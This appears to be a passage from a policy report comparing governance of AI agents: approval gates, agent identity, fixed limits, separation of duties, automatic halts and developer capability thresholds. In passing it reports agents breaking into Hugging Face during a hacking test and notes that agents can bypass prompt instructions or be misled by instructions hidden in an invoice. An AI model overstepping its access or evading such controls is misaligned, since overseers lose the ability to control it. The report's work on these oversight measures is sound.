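IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent workflow at scale. It recommends requiring approval before high-stakes or irreversible steps and regularly checking that the approvals still work, for example by monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take. If a reviewer approves everything within two seconds, the approval step has probably stopped working. IMDA also prefers that the surrounding software enforce approval rules, because an agent can bypass or "forget" an instruction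 in its prompt.

In one case study, Dayos, which automates business software, scored its own IT requests on how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the cause and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

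Dayos's scoring counts password resets as fully reversible, but an impostor who obtains one could copy confidential files before anyone notices. Dayos's three questions also work only if someone imagines the worst use of an action as well as honest mistakes.

### Agent standards in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards and security guidance, much of which private companies also use. In February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out a programme to support industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. NIST asked for comments on agent security and on how to identify and authorise agents.

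Agents raise a problem of identity that plain LLMs do not. If an agent makes a payment using a bank employee's password, the bank's records show that the employee made it, and the bank cannot withdraw the agent's access without locking out the employee. An agent with its own identity can have narrower permissions, and investigators can tell its actions from a person's.

A separate NIST project is adapting the agency's main catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* plans one set of controls each for LLM assistants, single agents and systems of several agents, which is close to the division between LLMs, agents and agentic systems. It also plans sets for predictive AI and for developers. The title follows a September 2026 executive order that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".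 By late October, the project had published an outline for predictive AI but no draft for agents.

| Framework | For a model or LLM assistant | Added for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation and a summary of training data, with testing and security for systemic-risk models | No duties specific to agents, but a high-risk agent needs oversight that matches its autonomy |
| Singapore | General principles such as transparency and fairness | Limits on tools, an identity of its own, approval before irreversible steps, tests of tool use |
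| NIST, planned | Security controls for LLM assistants | Separate controls for single agents and for several agents, with work on identity and authorisation |

### Limits and halts in finance

Financial firms have let software place orders without human approval for decades, because people can't check orders at the speed of modern trading. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them.

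An approval gate could not have kept up with those orders, and the warnings had no effect. The most useful control in such a case is a fixed limit that works without anyone's attention. A US rule adopted in 2010 requires brokers to automatically block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. Such a limit works only if the broker applies it at the point where orders leave its systems. The rule already applied to Knight, and the securities regulator later fined the firm for inadequate controls.

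Banks also separate duties. The employee who enters a supplier's new bank details cannot approve the first payment to that account, so a fraud needs two people. A bank could apply the same rule to agents by preventing the agent that prepares payments from releasing them. A second agent running on the same model would be a poor substitute for the second person, because an instruction hidden in an invoice could mislead both agents.

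Automatic halts contain the damage when limits fail. US stock markets generally pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, pause again at 13% and close for the day at 20%. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately.

Supervisors have mostly extended this approach to agents. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act without human approval, exceed their intended authority and take actions that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms decide where to involve a person, track what agents do and restrict their behaviour. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover agents. Under these, financial firms would assess each use of AI by its impact, complexity and how much they rely on it.

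Fixed limits would suit clinical agents too. A hospital could block any prednisolone order above a set dose, which would stop a tenfold error without a reviewer having to spot it. But a dose limit can't cap harm the way a payment limit does, because the size of a dose doesn't measure harm directly, as an amount of money does. A dose of 60 mg may save one patient's sight and seriously harm another who has an untreated infection. Clinical agents therefore need approval more often than payment agents do when the amount looks normal.

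### Independent safety systems in critical infrastructure

Accidents at power stations and chemical plants can cause harm that money cannot undo, so their controls are a closer model for medicine. Many plants have a safety system with its own sensors and valves, separate from the software that runs the process. If the pressure passes a set limit, the safety system shuts the process down, whatever the control software is doing. This system is usually simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly.

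In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published principles for using AI with the computers that control physical equipment. They advised against letting LLMs make safety decisions in these settings. An agent might still explain an alarm or suggest when to service a pump, as long as the separate safety system stays in place.

European law makes a similar distinction, but bases it on the software's purpose. The July regulation clarifies that software performs a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant only to improve performance or efficiency. An agent that schedules a waterworks' pumps to save electricity might therefore fall outside the high-risk class, while one that prevents flooding would not, even if both can open the same valves.

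| Control | Finance | Critical infrastructure | Proposed for clinical agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Maximum order or total exposure | Safe range for pressure or temperature | Cap on bookings per hour, maximum dose |
| Separation of duties | One person enters a payment, another releases it | Safety system independent of the control software | Agent prepares an order, a doctor places it |
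| Automatic halt | Trading pause, cancellation of open orders | Shutdown to a known safe state | Pause, with staff ready to take over |

The automatic halt is the hardest of these to copy. Engineers design a chemical plant with a safe state to return to, although even industrial plants cannot always stop safely, since disconnecting a large power station can overload the rest of the grid. A hospital's referral service has no such state, because if it stops on a Friday evening, a patient with blurred vision still needs a scan. The clinical equivalent of a safety shutdown is a person who takes over at once, and keeping someone available costs much more than installing a shutdown valve.

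### How developers tie safeguards to capability

Leading AI developers instead use capability thresholds, which they set out in safety frameworks. They test each new model against these thresholds and add safeguards when a model reaches one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" capability if it could open new ones. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

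Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how such a threshold works. The company had not established that the model had passed the threshold, but it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As a precaution, it released the model with filters against requests for such help and stronger protection against theft of the model.

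These safeguards apply regardless of how a customer plans to use the system. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse websites, fill in forms and make purchases. The company applied its High safeguards because of what the system might know about biology, and handled purchases separately by having the agent ask for confirmation. A hospital therefore learns little from a capability rating about whether an agent will book the right scan.

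Capability is also hard to measure. A model may do much better with a new tool or better instructions than it did in the developer's tests, and developers mostly judge their own products under rules they can revise. The EU's computing threshold is easier to check but cruder, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with less computing.

### What each basis would misplace

Sorting systems by use makes sense because harm depends heavily on the setting. An error that would be a nuisance in meeting notes can lead to someone losing a home if it occurs in a loan decision. Regulators can also draw on what people in each sector already know about its risks. But a list of uses misses systems that are dangerous outside any listed use. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test at their developer, and such testing is not a high-risk use under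 the Act.

Capability thresholds would have covered those agents, because the frameworks measure hacking ability directly. The frameworks also make the developer responsible for safeguards, and only the developer can protect the model from theft or test it before thousands of companies build on it. But they would understate the risk of a small, outdated model that screens job applicants. Although such a model could not help anyone build a weapon, it could unfairly reject thousands of people before anyone compared the results.

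The argument for sorting agents by their power to act is that an organisation can see and change their permissions, whatever the supplier calls the product and whichever model it runs on. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that without grades of autonomy, regulators may hold very different agents to the same standard, which would burden some needlessly and leave others with too little oversight. But a scheme based only on power to act would rank a chatbot with no tools near the bottom, even though one such chatbot gave dangerous advice about a brain bleed in the UK trial with members of the public.

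These approaches can work together because different parties hold the information each one needs. A developer can test whether a model can find weaknesses in software, which a bank has no means of doing. The bank, unlike the developer, knows how large a payment it can afford to lose and can quickly set that limit. The supplier between them decides which uses to advertise and which tools to include, so it is best placed to prevent an office assistant from unintentionally becoming a credit-scoring system.
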